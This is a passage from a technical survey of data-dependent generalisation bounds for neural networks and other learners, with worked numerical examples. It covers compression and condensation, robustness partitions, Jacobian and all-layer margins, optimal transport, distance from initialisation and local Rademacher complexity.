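For 10,000 training points, the bound is vacuous above about 490 detectors, or one for every 20 points. The count N^k is slightly larger than necessary because the order of the detectors doesn't matter. Correcting for this lowers the bound for 50 detectors from 9.4% to 7.9%.

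This bound requires the classifier to be correct on all the remaining points. If it makes some errors, Hoeffding's inequality replaces the exponential step, and the test error is at most the error rate on the remaining points plus √( (k·log N + log(N/η)) / (2(N − k)) ). For ten detectors and 10,000 points, this term is 10 percentage points, compared with a bound of 2 when the classifier makes no errors on those points.

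The argument holds only if we set the width n of the first layer and the range λ in advance, as in the experiments. The original algorithm takes both from the training data, but we can extend the argument to cover it with a slightly larger bound. One more training point, the farthest from the origin, fixes λ, and a union bound over all widths adds log(n(n+1)) to the numerator. For ten detectors, 5,000 first-layer neurons and 10,000 training points, the bound rises from 2.0% to 2.2%.

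The number of detectors is at most M⁻ with high probability, so a covering of the support with few red balls guarantees a small test error before training. In the line example with a gap of 0.01, ignoring the theorem's constants, the bound on test error with 10,000 training points is 38% for the uniform cover, which uses 199 balls per class, and 2% for the adaptive cover, which uses ten. After training, we can count the network's detectors and apply the bound without knowing anything about the support.

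### Storing only some of the training points

The compression bound also applies to condensation, in which a nearest-neighbour classifier stores only some of the training points. The stored subset is consistent if the nearest stored point to each training point has the same label. A classifier that stores a consistent subset of m points makes no errors on the sample and has k = m, whereas the detectors need two points each. If condensation keeps 300 of 10,000 points, the test error is at most 29%, and if it keeps ten, at most 1%.

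*Guarantees on Nearest-Neighbor Condensation heuristics* measures the difficulty of a data set by its number of border points and its number of distinct nearest enemies. If we divide space into regions by nearest data point, a border point is one whose region touches the region of a point with another label. A point's nearest enemy is the closest point with another label. Adding points deep inside a class need not increase either count. Voronoi condensation keeps all the border points, but nobody knows how to extend its algorithm to higher dimensions.

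Condensation adapts to the boundary much as mutual covering does. A subset is selective if each training point is closer to some stored point than to its nearest enemy, the closest training point with a different label. Points farther from the boundary can therefore be farther from a stored point. *Coresets for the Nearest-Neighbor Rule* (2020) makes the condition stricter by dividing the distance to the nearest enemy by 1 + a, where a ≥ 0. For a = 2, the permitted distance is a third of the distance to the nearest enemy, the same limit that ensured that neighbours in a ball share a label.

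In the line example with a = 0, it is enough to store the red point and the blue point closest to the gap. For 10,000 training points, the compression bound is then 0.3%, far better than with ten detectors. With a = 2, the classifier needs about seven points per class, and the bound is 1.4%. The extra points allow approximate searches, which are much faster on large data sets. Far from the boundary, the two points next to the gap are almost equally distant, so an approximate search may return the wrong one. With the stricter condition, an approximate search still labels every training point correctly as long as the point it returns is at most 1 + a times as far away as the nearest.

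### Dividing the input space in advance

Other guarantees divide the space of labelled examples into cells before seeing the sample. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, call a learning method (K, ε)-robust if there are K cells such that any new example has a loss within ε of the loss of every training example in its cell. For a loss between 0 and 1, they prove that with probability at least 1 − η,

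|gap| ≤ ε + √( (2K·log 2 + 2·log(1/η)) / N ).

The term ε accounts for differences in loss within cells. The square root accounts for the difference between each cell's share of the sample and its true probability. The absolute values of these differences sum to twice the largest such difference for any set of cells. There are 2^K sets, so a union bound over them contributes K·log 2. The bound therefore depends on K itself, whereas a bound from a cover of the function class depends on the logarithm of the cover's size.

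Suppose a classifier gives every input within γ of a training point the same label as that point. Xu and Mannor divide the input space into cells of diameter at most γ and split each cell in two by label, which makes ε 0 and K twice the covering number at radius γ/2. Take γ = 0.2, N = 60,000 and η = 0.05. If the inputs lie in the unit disc, K is at most 1,800 and the bound is 0.20. If they lie in the three-dimensional unit ball, K can be as large as 54,000, which gives a bound of 1.12.

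This partition is uniform. The definition allows cells of different sizes, but the cells cannot depend on the training set, and the decision boundary is unknown before training. Xu and Mannor allow a choice after training among partitions prepared in advance, one for each K, which adds a term 2·log(K(K+1)) inside the square root. This lets γ depend on the data, but the same γ still applies everywhere.

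A weaker condition, pseudo-robustness, allows some training points to violate the requirement, much as margin bounds allow margin errors. Suppose the smallest γ in the disc example is 0.02 but only 3% of the training points have a γ below 0.2. Requiring every point to satisfy the condition gives a K of up to 180,000 and a bound of 2.0. Allowing the 3% to violate it adds 0.03 to the earlier bound of 0.20, for a total of 0.23. Xu and Mannor also prove that a weak form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for a method to generalise as the sample grows. Their approach therefore loses no generality in principle, but K can be very large.

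### Counting only the occupied cells

Xu and Mannor suggested that adaptive partitions might reduce the dependence on K, and left this as an open problem. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, reduced it without adapting the cells. Let T be the number of cells that contain at least one training point. For a loss between 0 and 1, the square root in the bound becomes

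2.41·√( T·log(2K/η)/N ) + 2T·log(2K/η)/N.

Most cells are empty, and estimating their probabilities one by one would bring K back into the bound. Kawaguchi and colleagues instead use the fact that all the probabilities add up to 1. The total probability of the empty cells therefore equals the amount by which the occupied cells' combined share of the sample exceeds their combined true probability, so it is enough to estimate the occupied cells. If the cell probabilities fall off exponentially when ranked from largest to smallest, T grows only like a power of log N, however large K is.

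For MNIST and other image collections, Kawaguchi and colleagues compared the number of occupied cells, T, with the total number, K. When they projected about 60,000 images onto three random directions, fewer than 30 of the 100 cells were occupied. With these numbers and η = 0.05, the new term is about 0.16 and the old one 0.05, so the old bound is better. With T = 30, the new bound is better only if K is above about 1,600. Both bounds also contain ε, which is likely to be large after this projection because very different images share a cell.

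Without the projection, K is far larger. Kawaguchi and colleagues covered the original space with cells of side 0.1, which gives K = 10^784 for the 784 pixels of MNIST. The logarithm of K is 1,805, so the new term is below 1 only if all 60,000 images fall into at most three cells. T was extremely small compared with K, but K is so large that T could still be far more than three. The new bound is exponentially better than the old one, but it can still be vacuous.

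The cells are uniform in both the original space and the projected space. A third version assigns each input to the closest image in an unlabelled set, which must be separate from the labelled images in the training loss. Its cells are smaller where images are common, so their size depends on the density of the images rather than the decision boundary.

### Regions that the network creates

Hwang (2024), in *Generalization bounds for regression and classification on adaptive covering input domains*, takes as its cells the regions that the trained network creates in the input space. For a classifier, each region has a single predicted label. The partition is adaptive, so the regions can differ in size and shape, but the bound treats them as uniform because it depends only on γ, the radius of the smallest ball that can enclose any one of them.

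For classification, Hwang bounds the test error by the training error plus γ^(d−1)·V·L, where V is the volume of the unit ball in d − 1 dimensions and L is the length of the true decision boundary. An input can add to the error only if it is within γ of this boundary. The second term is the volume of a tube of radius γ around a curve of length L, which is appropriate in the plane, where the boundary is a curve. But in three or more dimensions, the boundary between two classes is normally a surface, and the volume within γ of a surface shrinks like γ, not like γ^(d−1).

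This affects the claim that classification needs far fewer examples than regression. According to Hwang, reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/(d−1)) examples for classification and ε^(−d) for regression. In ten dimensions with ε = 0.01, that is about 170 examples for classification and 10²⁰ for regression. If the volume near the boundary shrinks like γ, classification also needs on the order of ε^(−d) examples, so it loses this advantage.

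The bound also assumes that every point of the input domain is within γ of a training point. By the volume argument, this takes at least (1/γ)^d training points in the unit ball, or 10¹⁰ for γ = 0.1 and d = 10. Hwang argues that larger networks generalise better because they have smaller regions and hence a smaller γ. But the argument requires each region to contain a training point, so for a fixed sample it stops applying once the network has more regions than training points.

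## Can a cover of the network class depend on the data and the training run?

Hoeffding's inequality does not give a valid bound if we train a network and then define the function class to contain only that network. For the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10 and η = 0.01, applying it to this one-member class would bound the gap by 0.0073, but the AlexNet that Bartlett and colleagues trained on random labels had a gap of about 0.9.

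The union bound works only if the list of functions does not depend on the sample. A list made after training changes with the sample, so a valid union bound would have to include every function that could appear on the list for some sample, which may be the whole original class. The same problem affects both a cover built around the trained network and the class of all networks that are smooth near the training points.

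### Measuring the cover on the sample

One solution is to compare the sample with a second, imaginary sample of n examples. If a function's test loss is well above its training loss, its loss on the second sample is probably well above its training loss too, because the second sample played no part in training. So it is enough to show that no function in the class has very different average losses on the two samples.

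We pair each example in one sample with an example in the other. All 2n examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so swapping the members of a pair doesn't change any probability. We can therefore fix the 2n examples, cover the class using its outputs on them, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member belongs to the real sample. The cover depends on the examples but not on the coin tosses, so we can take a union bound over the cover, with the probability taken over the tosses. This kind of argument lets Bartlett and colleagues measure the distance between two networks using only their outputs on the training inputs.

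The learner has only n of these 2n examples, and many theorems therefore use the largest cover that any set of inputs could require. Antos, Kégl and colleagues (2002), in *Data-dependent margin-based generalization bounds for classification*, proved that a complexity measured on the real sample can replace this worst case, since it varies little from one sample to another. Their theorem uses the fat-shattering dimension. With probability at least 1 − η, the test error of every function in the class is at most its share of training points with margin below γ, plus

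√( (9k + 12.5·log(8/η))·log(32en/k)·log(128n) / n ),

where k is the fat-shattering dimension on the training inputs at scale γ/8.

The measured dimension can be much smaller than the worst case. One of their examples is a class of weighted averages of ramp functions on a line, with slopes of at most 2α. At scale γ, the dimension is the size of the largest subset of the data whose gaps dᵢ between neighbours satisfy Σ 1/dᵢ ≤ α/γ. If α/γ = 100 and the data can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the dimension is at most 11, which 11 evenly spaced points attain. If the data instead form two clusters of width 0.001 around 1/4 and 3/4, one point from each cluster gives a sum of about 2, but any third point adds at least 1,000, so the dimension is 2.

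The constants in the theorem are large. For k = 10, n = 60,000 and η = 0.01, the complexity term is 0.78. The dimension can also be hard to compute. Antos and colleagues show that finding it exactly is NP-hard for functions of several variables with a limited slope, so they use a greedy algorithm that gives upper and lower limits on it.

Their alternative bound avoids covers. It splits the sample in half and finds the function in the class whose error on the second half most exceeds its margin error on the first. This excess replaces the complexity term, and the bound adds another 0.020 for the same n and η. Up to a small constant factor, this bound is never worse than the other theorem's, but computing it requires a search over the whole class.

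### Splitting the confidence in advance

We can also prepare a list of classes before seeing the data. Class j contains all networks whose weights have norm at most 2^j, and we give it η/(j(j+1)) of the failure probability, as we did for network sizes. After training, we use the bound for the smallest class that contains the network. For j = 20, which allows a norm of about a million, splitting the failure probability adds 6.0 to log(2/η) and raises the Hoeffding term for 60,000 examples from 0.0066 to 0.0097. Rounding the norm up to a power of two can also double a complexity term that is proportional to the norm.

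This term grows with the number of properties we choose after training. With a hundred properties, each at grid position 20, it is 0.071.

A prior applies this idea to individual functions. Before seeing the data, we give each function f in a countable class a weight p(f), with the weights summing to at most 1, and let its bound fail with probability η·p(f). Then log(1/p(f)) replaces log N. For example, a function with weight e^(−1000) gets a bound of 0.092. The prior can favour functions we expect training to find, but it cannot depend on the sample. In a continuous class, the prior probability of a small ball around f replaces p(f).

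### Slopes measured on the training examples

The product of spectral norms in Bartlett and colleagues' bound limits how steep a network can be at any input, including inputs that never occur. A Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of a layer's outputs with respect to an earlier layer, describes the steepness at one input. Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, replaced the product with the spectral norms of Jacobians measured on the training examples.

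The class of networks with small Jacobians on the training examples depends on the sample, so Wei and Ma change the loss instead of restricting the class. They fix limits in advance for the Jacobian norms and for the lengths of the hidden layers' output vectors. The augmented loss equals the original loss wherever the network stays within all the limits, and rises to 1 as any of these quantities goes from its limit to twice its limit. This definition applies to every network at every input, so the class of augmented losses is the same for every sample. If the trained network stays within the limits on all the training examples, its augmented training loss equals its ordinary training loss. Its test loss is at most its augmented test loss, which an ordinary covering bound controls.

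Covering the augmented losses is the hard part. The augmented loss is flat wherever the network is too steep, but the limits involve Jacobians, which change with the input and can make the augmented loss steep. Limiting only the Jacobians of the output did not solve this, so Wei and Ma limited the Jacobians between every pair of layers. They proved that the steepness of the augmented loss is then at most a polynomial in the limits. A union bound over possible limits extends the result to all networks.

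In a simplified version of their theorem, the main factor is σ/γ + r³σ², where r is the number of weight matrices, σ is the largest Jacobian norm on the training set and γ is the smallest margin. If σ = 5 and γ = 1, the factor for ten matrices is about 25,000, while the product of ten spectral norms of 2 is 1,024. For 30 matrices the factor is about 675,000 and the product is about a billion. The factor is therefore smaller than the product only in deeper networks, though the full theorem treats each pair of layers separately and can be tighter.

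The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes the ReLU. Wei and Ma sketch a ReLU version, but it depends on the inverses of the ReLUs' inputs, and these inputs can be very close to 0. In their experiments on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation, penalising large Jacobians during training reduced a network's test error from 10.44% to 8.25%. This supports using Jacobians to measure complexity, but doesn't establish how tight the bound is.

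### Replacing the smallest margin with an average

This bound still uses the smallest margin and the largest Jacobians, so one difficult example can determine it. *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification* (Wei and Ma, 2019) removes this dependence by using the all-layer margin. Suppose we can disturb every layer of a network at once, and we measure each disturbance relative to the length of the layer's input. The all-layer margin m of an example is the smallest total disturbance that makes the network misclassify it, where the total is the square root of the sum of the squares. For a linear classifier and inputs of length 1, it equals the ordinary margin.

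The all-layer margin m is easier to cover than the ordinary margin. If we replace each layer i by one that differs from it by at most εᵢ, relative to the length of its input, then m changes by at most √(Σ εᵢ²). We can treat the change in each layer as a disturbance and add it to the disturbance that caused the misclassification, so an error in an early layer is not multiplied by the spectral norms of the later layers. If the log covering number of layer i is Cᵢ²/ε², the log covering number for the all-layer margin is (ΣCᵢ)²/ε², which depends on a sum over layers instead of a product.

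For every network that makes no training errors, the test error is then at most of order

(ΣCᵢ/√n) · √(average of 1/m²) · log²n,

plus small terms. Consider 99 training points with a margin of 1 and one with a margin of 0.01. The average of 1/m² is (99 + 10,000)/100 ≈ 101, and its square root is about 10. A bound that uses the smallest margin has a factor of 100 instead. But without the hard point the factor would be 1, so that point still accounts for 99% of the average.

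| Training points | Points with margin 0.01 | 1/(smallest margin) | √(average of 1/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 10.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 1.4 |
| 60,000 | 1 | 100 | 1.1 |
| 60,000 | 600 | 100 | 10.0 |

If all the other margins are 1, a single point dominates the average when its margin is below about 1/√n, which is 0.1 for 100 points and 0.004 for 60,000. More data doesn't help if a fixed share of the examples is hard, and it can then be better to count the hard points as errors. With a complexity factor of 0.01 and ignoring logarithms, the average gives a bound of 0.10 for the sample of 100 points. A margin bound with γ just below 1 gives 0.02, half of which comes from counting the hard point as an error.

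Wei and Ma also prove bounds that shrink faster than 1/√n, but these give more weight to small margins. One version uses the eighth power of 1/m and shrinks like n^(−0.8). With 60,000 points and a single layer of complexity 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this version lowers the bound from 0.004 to 0.00015 if every margin is 1, but raises it from 0.04 to about 0.09 if 1% of the margins are 0.01 instead.

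The all-layer margin is hard to compute, so Wei and Ma derive a lower bound on it from each example's margin, Jacobians and hidden layers. If one example has margin 0.1 and Jacobian norm 1, and another has margin 1 and Jacobian norm 10, the ratio of Jacobian norm to margin is 10 for both. The earlier bound combines the largest Jacobian norm with the smallest margin, which gives 100.

They also trained networks to have larger all-layer margins. On CIFAR-10, the error of a large convolutional network fell from 3.82% to 3.00%, and with 20% random labels it fell from 8.17% to 6.01%. These are the best validation errors from single runs, so the exact improvements are uncertain. The bound is still hard to use as a numerical guarantee, because log²n is about 121 for 60,000 examples and the theorem has an unspecified constant.

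### The average slope of a function

Later work applied the same idea to a function without reference to its layers. *Functions with average smoothness* (Ashlagi, Gottlieb and Kontorovich, 2020) defines the slope of f at a point x as the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| divided by the distance from x to x′, over all other points x′. The Lipschitz constant of f is its largest slope, and the paper replaces it with the average slope over the data distribution.

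A function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is 0 on the left, rises linearly to 1 across a strip of width 0.01 in the middle, and is 1 on the right has a Lipschitz constant of 100. If the slope at each point is the steepest slope from that point to any other, the average slope for uniformly distributed data is about 8.8. Narrowing the strip to 0.0001 raises the Lipschitz constant to 10,000 but the average slope to only about 18. The theorems also hold for a weaker average, the largest value of s times the probability that the slope is at least s. This is about 2 for both functions, and still 2 if the function jumps straight from 0 to 1.

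Let L be a limit on this weaker average. The probability that the slope exceeds 4L/t² is then at most t²/4. Outside that steep region, some function with Lipschitz constant 4L/t² agrees with f, and we can approximate it to within t/2 everywhere. Inside the steep region the error may be as large as 1, but the region is so improbable that it adds only t/2 to the root mean square error. A cover of the functions with Lipschitz constant 4L/t² therefore gives a cover of the larger class at radius t. For data of doubling dimension k and diameter at most 1, the result is

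log N(t) ≤ (128L/t³)^k · log(16/t).

The corresponding estimate for functions with Lipschitz constant K is (16K/t)^k · log(8/t). Ignoring the logarithms, the average slope L gives a smaller estimate only if K is more than 8/t² times L. At t = 0.1, K must be more than 800 times L, which is true of the function with the narrower strip but not of the other.

This cover measures distance over the whole distribution, but a generalisation bound needs a cover on the sample. Two functions that agree on almost all of the distribution could still differ on many sampled points. Ashlagi and colleagues proved that, with high probability, no pair of functions in the class does this on a large scale. The additional error is of order √L·n^(−1/(8k)). Halving it takes 256 times as many examples for k = 1 and about 10²⁴ times as many for k = 10. The theorem shows which property of a function matters, but it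 gives no useful guarantee for image classifiers.

Ashlagi and colleagues' class is unusual because it depends on the unknown distribution. The theory still applies because the class doesn't depend on the sample, but a learner can never be certain that a function belongs to it. They therefore give an algorithm that extends labels from the sample to the whole space. In regression, if the learner accepts small changes to the labels, the average slope of the extended function is with high probability at most a constant times the slope on the sample.

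### Matching new examples with training examples

Optimal transport gives another way to use a slope measured after training. It pairs each new example with a training example that has the same label. If the loss has slope at most K in the input, the losses on a pair differ by at most K times the distance between the two inputs. The generalisation gap is therefore at most K times the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance in the best pairing. The best pairing depends on the data but not on the network, so it works for every function at once, without a union bound.

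The Wasserstein distance between a sample and its distribution depends on the dimension of the data. In k dimensions, with k above 2, it can shrink as slowly as n^(−1/k), where n is the sample size. For 60,000 examples, n^(−1/k) is 0.026 in three dimensions, 0.33 in ten, and 0.99 in the 784 dimensions of MNIST's pixels.

*Measuring Generalization with Optimal Transport* (2021) replaced the Rademacher complexity with the expected cost of matching two random subsets of the data, computed from the network's learned features. The cost is low when the features of each class are concentrated. Margins normalised by this cost correlated well with the generalisation error on PGDL, a collection of trained networks for testing such predictions. This correlation helps to rank networks but does not guarantee that any particular network will generalise well.

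In *Instance-Dependent Generalization Bounds via Optimal Transport*, Hou, Kassraie and colleagues (2023) proved bounds that depend on the local steepness of the learned function in the data space. A steep region matters less if matched examples do not lie on opposite sides of it. The bounds don't depend on the number of weights, because they depend on the function and not on how the network represents it. They also shrink faster if the data lie on a low-dimensional surface. Hou and colleagues report that the values for neural networks were meaningful and reflected the effects of common regularisation methods.

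*Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (2026) measures slopes only between given points. It concerns graph neural networks, which make predictions about the nodes of a network such as a citation graph. In the transductive setting, the learner has the test inputs but not their labels, and a random split decides which points are for training. For each class, the theorem multiplies the largest slope of the margin between pairs of the given points by the expected transport distance between the training and test features of that class. It sums these products over classes, divides by γ, and adds a term for differences in class proportions and a term for the random split. For 1,000 training points, 1,000 test points and a failure probability of 1%, the random-split term is 0.068.

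Slopes elsewhere in the space don't matter here, because the network never has to label any other points. But the bound still uses the largest slope between given points, not an average. Computing the transport distances exactly also requires the labels of the test points, which the learner doesn't have.

### Distance from the initial weights

Training starts from random weights that do not depend on the training data, so a class of networks close to those weights can validly be chosen in advance, even though it depends on the training run. This can help because gradient methods often leave the weights of wide networks close to where they started.

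Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, study networks with one hidden layer. For a network with a single output, let w_j be the input weights of hidden neuron j, w_j⁰ their initial values, and v_j the neuron's output weight. The path norm of the distance from initialisation is

κ = Σ |v_j| · ‖w_j − w_j⁰‖.

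A neuron contributes to κ only if it has moved and the output uses it. For inputs of length 1, and a loss and activation function with slopes of at most 1, the generalisation gap is at most of order κ/√n, plus a term for the initial network and a small term for the failure probability. Lei and Xie note that, under a common initialisation, the term for the initial network does not grow with the width.

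Earlier bounds used the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. The product of the Frobenius norm of the output weights and that of the distance moved is at least κ. The product equals κ if all neurons have output weights of the same size and move equally far. If all m output weights are 1/√m and only one neuron moves, κ is smaller than the product by a factor of √m, which is 512 for 262,144 neurons.

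The proof groups neurons by how far they have moved, so that distances within a group differ by at most a factor of two. For each group, it bounds the change in a neuron's output divided by the distance the neuron moved. The groups and the initial weights don't depend on the data, so a union bound over the groups and neurons is valid, and it introduces only a logarithm. As the width grows from 64 to 262,144 neurons, the theorem's width-dependent factor rises only from 7.8 to 11.5.

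Lei and Xie also prove a lower bound on the Rademacher complexity for ReLU networks with one output. It contains the same terms as the upper bound, apart from this logarithmic factor and the constants. The constant on the main term that depends on distance is 4.24 in the upper bound and 0.18 in the lower bound. A better proof could therefore reduce the bound for the whole class by a factor of 24 or more, but it could not remove the dependence on the distance.

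Lei and Xie tested their bound on two easy problems, telling 1s from 7s in 13,007 MNIST images and aeroplanes from cars in 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The widest network had more than 200 million weights. They calculated their bound and several earlier ones with all the constants included, and only theirs stayed below 1 in every setting.

This is a meaningful but modest numerical guarantee for networks with far more weights than examples. Random guessing between two balanced classes has an error of 0.5, so a bound must be below 0.5 to guarantee anything better. Training stopped once the training error fell below 0.1, or after 20 passes through MNIST or 50 through CIFAR-10, which limited how far the weights could move. The theorem does not cover deeper networks.

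### The next step of an optimiser

*Learning in the Right Directions* (Rana, Das and colleagues, 2026) defines complexity in a way that depends on the training algorithm. It considers a single training step, in which an optimiser computes the average gradient h of the loss on a batch of B examples and turns it into an update u. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses h itself, while Adam rescales each coordinate using averages of past gradients.

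Let U be the set of updates that the optimiser could make from its current state, for a range of batch gradients chosen before drawing the batch. Let ξᵢ be the difference between the gradient for example i and the average gradient g over the whole distribution. The algorithmically adjusted directional Rademacher complexity is

R = E [ largest value of |(1/B)·Σ sᵢ·⟨ξᵢ, u⟩| over all u in U ],

where the sᵢ are random signs. It is large if some possible update lines up well with the noise in the gradients. The functions in this class correspond to directions of movement from one fixed network, whereas the usual Rademacher complexity compares different networks.

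With probability at least 1 − η, all updates in U satisfy

|⟨h − g, u⟩| ≤ 2R + M·√(2·log(1/η)/B),

where M is the largest possible error for a single example. The same batch determines the update and measures the gradient, but this is allowed because the bound covers every update in U. A second theorem subtracts this error, and a term for the curvature of the loss, from the improvement that the batch gradient predicts. If the predicted rate of improvement is 1, the error bound 0.4, the step size 0.1 and the curvature term 0.01, the guaranteed reduction in test loss is 0.1 × 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.05.

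These theorems guarantee a reduction in test loss only if the batch consists of new examples. If the optimiser draws its batches from a fixed training set, as usual, they apply to the average loss on that set. They don't bound the generalisation gap of the finished network. For such bounds, Rana and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Sachs and colleagues that uses the Rademacher complexity of classes that depend on the algorithm and the data.

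Rana and colleagues used a regression problem with four possible data points and a three-parameter network, which let them calculate R exactly. They compared SGD with Adam over 1,024 pairs of runs in each of six settings. Late in training, SGD had lower complexity and lower loss in three settings, and Adam had both in the other three. However, they had chosen these settings because the rankings by complexity and by loss agreed in preliminary runs, so the agreement is weak evidence that complexity predicts loss in general.

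They also fine-tuned the large language model Llama-3.3-70B by training 16.4 million added weights while keeping the original ones fixed. Every ten steps, their method estimated how much an SGD update and an Adam update would reduce the loss, subtracted an estimated complexity penalty from each reduction, and chose the update with the larger result. After 100 updates the loss was 1.087, compared with 1.167 for Adam and 1.294 for SGD. Each choice required at least 256 additional evaluations of the model on a text sequence. The penalty is a heuristic and does not have the theorem's guarantee, and Rana and colleagues gave no uncertainty intervals for the five runs.

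## What does localised complexity gain, and what does it assume?

A bound for a whole function class also covers functions that no training run would return, such as a network that mislabels half of all digits. Local Rademacher complexity excludes these by including only functions with small error or variance. As a result, according to Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke (2016), only a small neighbourhood of the best classifier affects how hard the class is to learn.

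This neighbourhood depends on the data distribution rather than the sample, so it avoids the problem with classes that we define after training. However, localisation assumes a link between a function's error and its variance.

### Small excess error and small variance

Let f* be the function in the class with the lowest test loss. The excess error of another function f is its test loss minus the test loss of f*. For each example, let D be the loss of f minus the loss of f*. The mean of D over new data is the excess error of f. If f has the lowest training loss in the class, the average of D over the training sample is at most 0, so the excess error of f is at most the mean of D minus that average.

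That difference depends on the variance of D. An average of n draws with variance v typically differs from its mean by √(v/n). For n = 60,000, this is 0.004 if v = 1 and 0.0004 if v = 0.01.

Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005), in *Local Rademacher Complexities*, assume that for some constant B and every function in the class,

variance of D ≤ B × excess error.

Under this condition, called the variance or Bernstein condition, a low excess error implies a low variance, which implies a small difference between mean and sample average, which implies a still lower excess error. The function ψ describes one round of this argument, where ψ(r) is an upper bound on B times the Rademacher complexity of those D whose variance is at most r. ψ(r) must never decrease and ψ(r)/√r must never increase, so ψ(r) = r has exactly one positive solution, the fixed point r*.

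For a class with d parameters and B = 1, ψ(r) is roughly √(r·d/n), so r* = d/n. If d = 60 and n = 60,000, then r* = 0.001. Starting from a variance bound of 1, applying ψ repeatedly gives 0.032, 0.0056, 0.0024 and 0.0015. A global bound stops at the first value, √(d/n) = 0.032. Repeating the argument brings the bound down towards d/n, so the error bound shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

Theorem 3.3 of the 2005 paper makes this precise. Let every function g in a class take values between a and b and satisfy the variance condition. With probability at least 1 − η, for every g in the class and any K > 1 chosen in advance,

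mean of g ≤ (K/(K−1)) × (sample average of g) + (704K/B)·r* + (11(b − a) + 26BK)·log(1/η)/n.

We bound the excess error by applying it to the differences D. The difference for the function with the lowest training loss has a sample average of at most 0, so we can drop the first term and take K close to 1.

The proof divides the class into shells within which the variance differs by at most a factor of four. It scales down the functions in the outer shells until no variance exceeds r, applies a concentration inequality to all of them together, and uses the growth condition on ψ to add up the shells. This technique, called peeling, multiplies the main part of the constant by 100. Adding up the shells contributes a factor of 5, which the proof squares, and their spacing contributes the remaining factor of 4.

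The constants 704 and 26 fall to 6 and 5 if ψ also bounds the complexity of the star-hull, which contains every function in the class multiplied by every factor between 0 and 1. The proof can then scale each function individually without using shells.

*A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) presents the same argument in a general form with three steps. It starts with an inequality that holds for any sample, then applies a concentration bound for functions near the best one, and finally uses a fixed-point argument to convert this bound into a rate.

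Covering numbers can be used to derive ψ. For two-valued functions with VC dimension k, Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson apply Dudley's integral only over radii up to √(2r), because no function in the local class is further than that from zero. The resulting r* is of order k·log(n/k)/n. For k = 10 and n = 60,000, this is 0.0014 without the constant, while √(k/n) is 0.013.

### An example with kernel eigenvalues

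A kernel is a function that measures the similarity between two inputs, and a kernel class consists of functions built from these similarities, with a limit on their norm. Such a class is shaped like an ellipsoid. Its functions are combinations of uncorrelated patterns, and the eigenvalue λⱼ is the largest mean square that pattern j can contribute. If we keep only functions with a mean square of at most r, we shorten every axis of the ellipsoid that is longer than √r. The Rademacher complexity of the remaining functions is at most

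√( (2/n)·Σ min(r, λⱼ) ),

and this is the right order if r and λ₁ are at least 1/n. For suitable losses, such as the squared loss with bounded errors, the fixed point is then, up to a constant, at most the smallest value over h of

h/n + √( (1/n)·Σ_{j>h} λⱼ ).

Each of the h largest patterns adds 1/n to the bound, as a parameter would, and the rest contribute through their total size. Setting h = 0 gives the global measure.

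Suppose the eigenvalues are λⱼ = 1/j² and n = 1,000,000. They sum to 1.64, so the global measure is √(1.64/1,000,000), or about 0.0013. The eigenvalues after the first h sum to about 1/h for h above 0, so the local measure is approximately the smallest value of h/n + √(1/(hn)). The best choice is h = 63, which gives 0.000063 + 0.000126, or about 0.00019. This is about seven times smaller than the global measure. The local measure shrinks like n^(−2/3), which is faster than 1/√n but slower than 1/n. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, it shrinks like log(n)/n.

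The global bound, however, has the smaller published constant. It multiplies the Rademacher complexity by 2, while the local theorem multiplies r* by 704, or by 6 in the star-hull version.

| Examples n | Global, × 2 | Local, × 704 | Local, × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 0.026 | 2.8 | 0.024 |
| 10⁶ | 0.0026 | 0.13 | 0.0011 |
| 10⁹ | 0.00008 | 0.0013 | 0.00001 |

At a million examples, the local bound with the constant 704 is about 50 times larger than the global one. The local bound becomes smaller only above roughly 2 × 10¹⁶ examples, or above about 7,500 if the constant is 6.

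These figures leave out the factors introduced by passing from functions to losses. For squared loss with errors of at most 1, including them raises r* to 0.00063. The bound on the excess error is then 0.45 for η = 0.01, compared with 0.010 for the global bound. Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson note that if they could apply the star-hull version, the constant 705 in this result would become 7, which would give a bound of 0.005 here. They say there is no reason to think their constants are optimal. The example supports the faster rate, but with the constants they proved, the localised bound gives no better guarantee than the global one at any realistic sample size.

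### When the variance condition fails

B depends on how noisy the labels are. Suppose two classifiers disagree on a tenth of all inputs. If the first is always right on those inputs, the second has an excess error of 0.1 and D has a variance of 0.09, so B can be 1. If the first is right on only 51% of them, the excess error is 0.002 but the variance is still about 0.1, so B must be at least about 50. Telling the two classifiers apart then takes on the order of 25,000 examples instead of about ten.

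For a class with d parameters, r*/B is about B·d/n. This local measure is smaller than √(d/n) only if B is below √(n/d), which is about 77 for d = 10 and n = 60,000.

The Tsybakov noise condition limits how many inputs have nearly random labels. Let p(x) be the probability that input x has label 1. The condition requires that, for some constants C and q and every ε > 0, the probability of drawing an input with |2p(x) − 1| < ε is at most Cε^q. Suppose a classifier disagrees with the best possible classifier on a share a of the inputs. The probability of drawing an input where they disagree and |2p(x) − 1| ≥ ε is at least a − Cε^q, so the excess error is at least ε(a − Cε^q). If we choose ε so that Cε^q = a/2, this bound is of order a^((q+1)/q). The variance of the difference between the two classifiers' losses is at most a, so it is at most of order (excess error)^(q/(q+1)).

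This is weaker than the variance condition, and the fixed point becomes (d/n)^((q+1)/(q+2)). When d/n = 0.001, the fixed point is 0.032 at q = 0, 0.01 at q = 1 and 0.004 at q = 3, and it approaches 0.001 as q grows. Massart and Nédélec (2006), in *Risk Bounds for Statistical Learning*, extended Tsybakov's analysis to other ways of measuring the size of a class.

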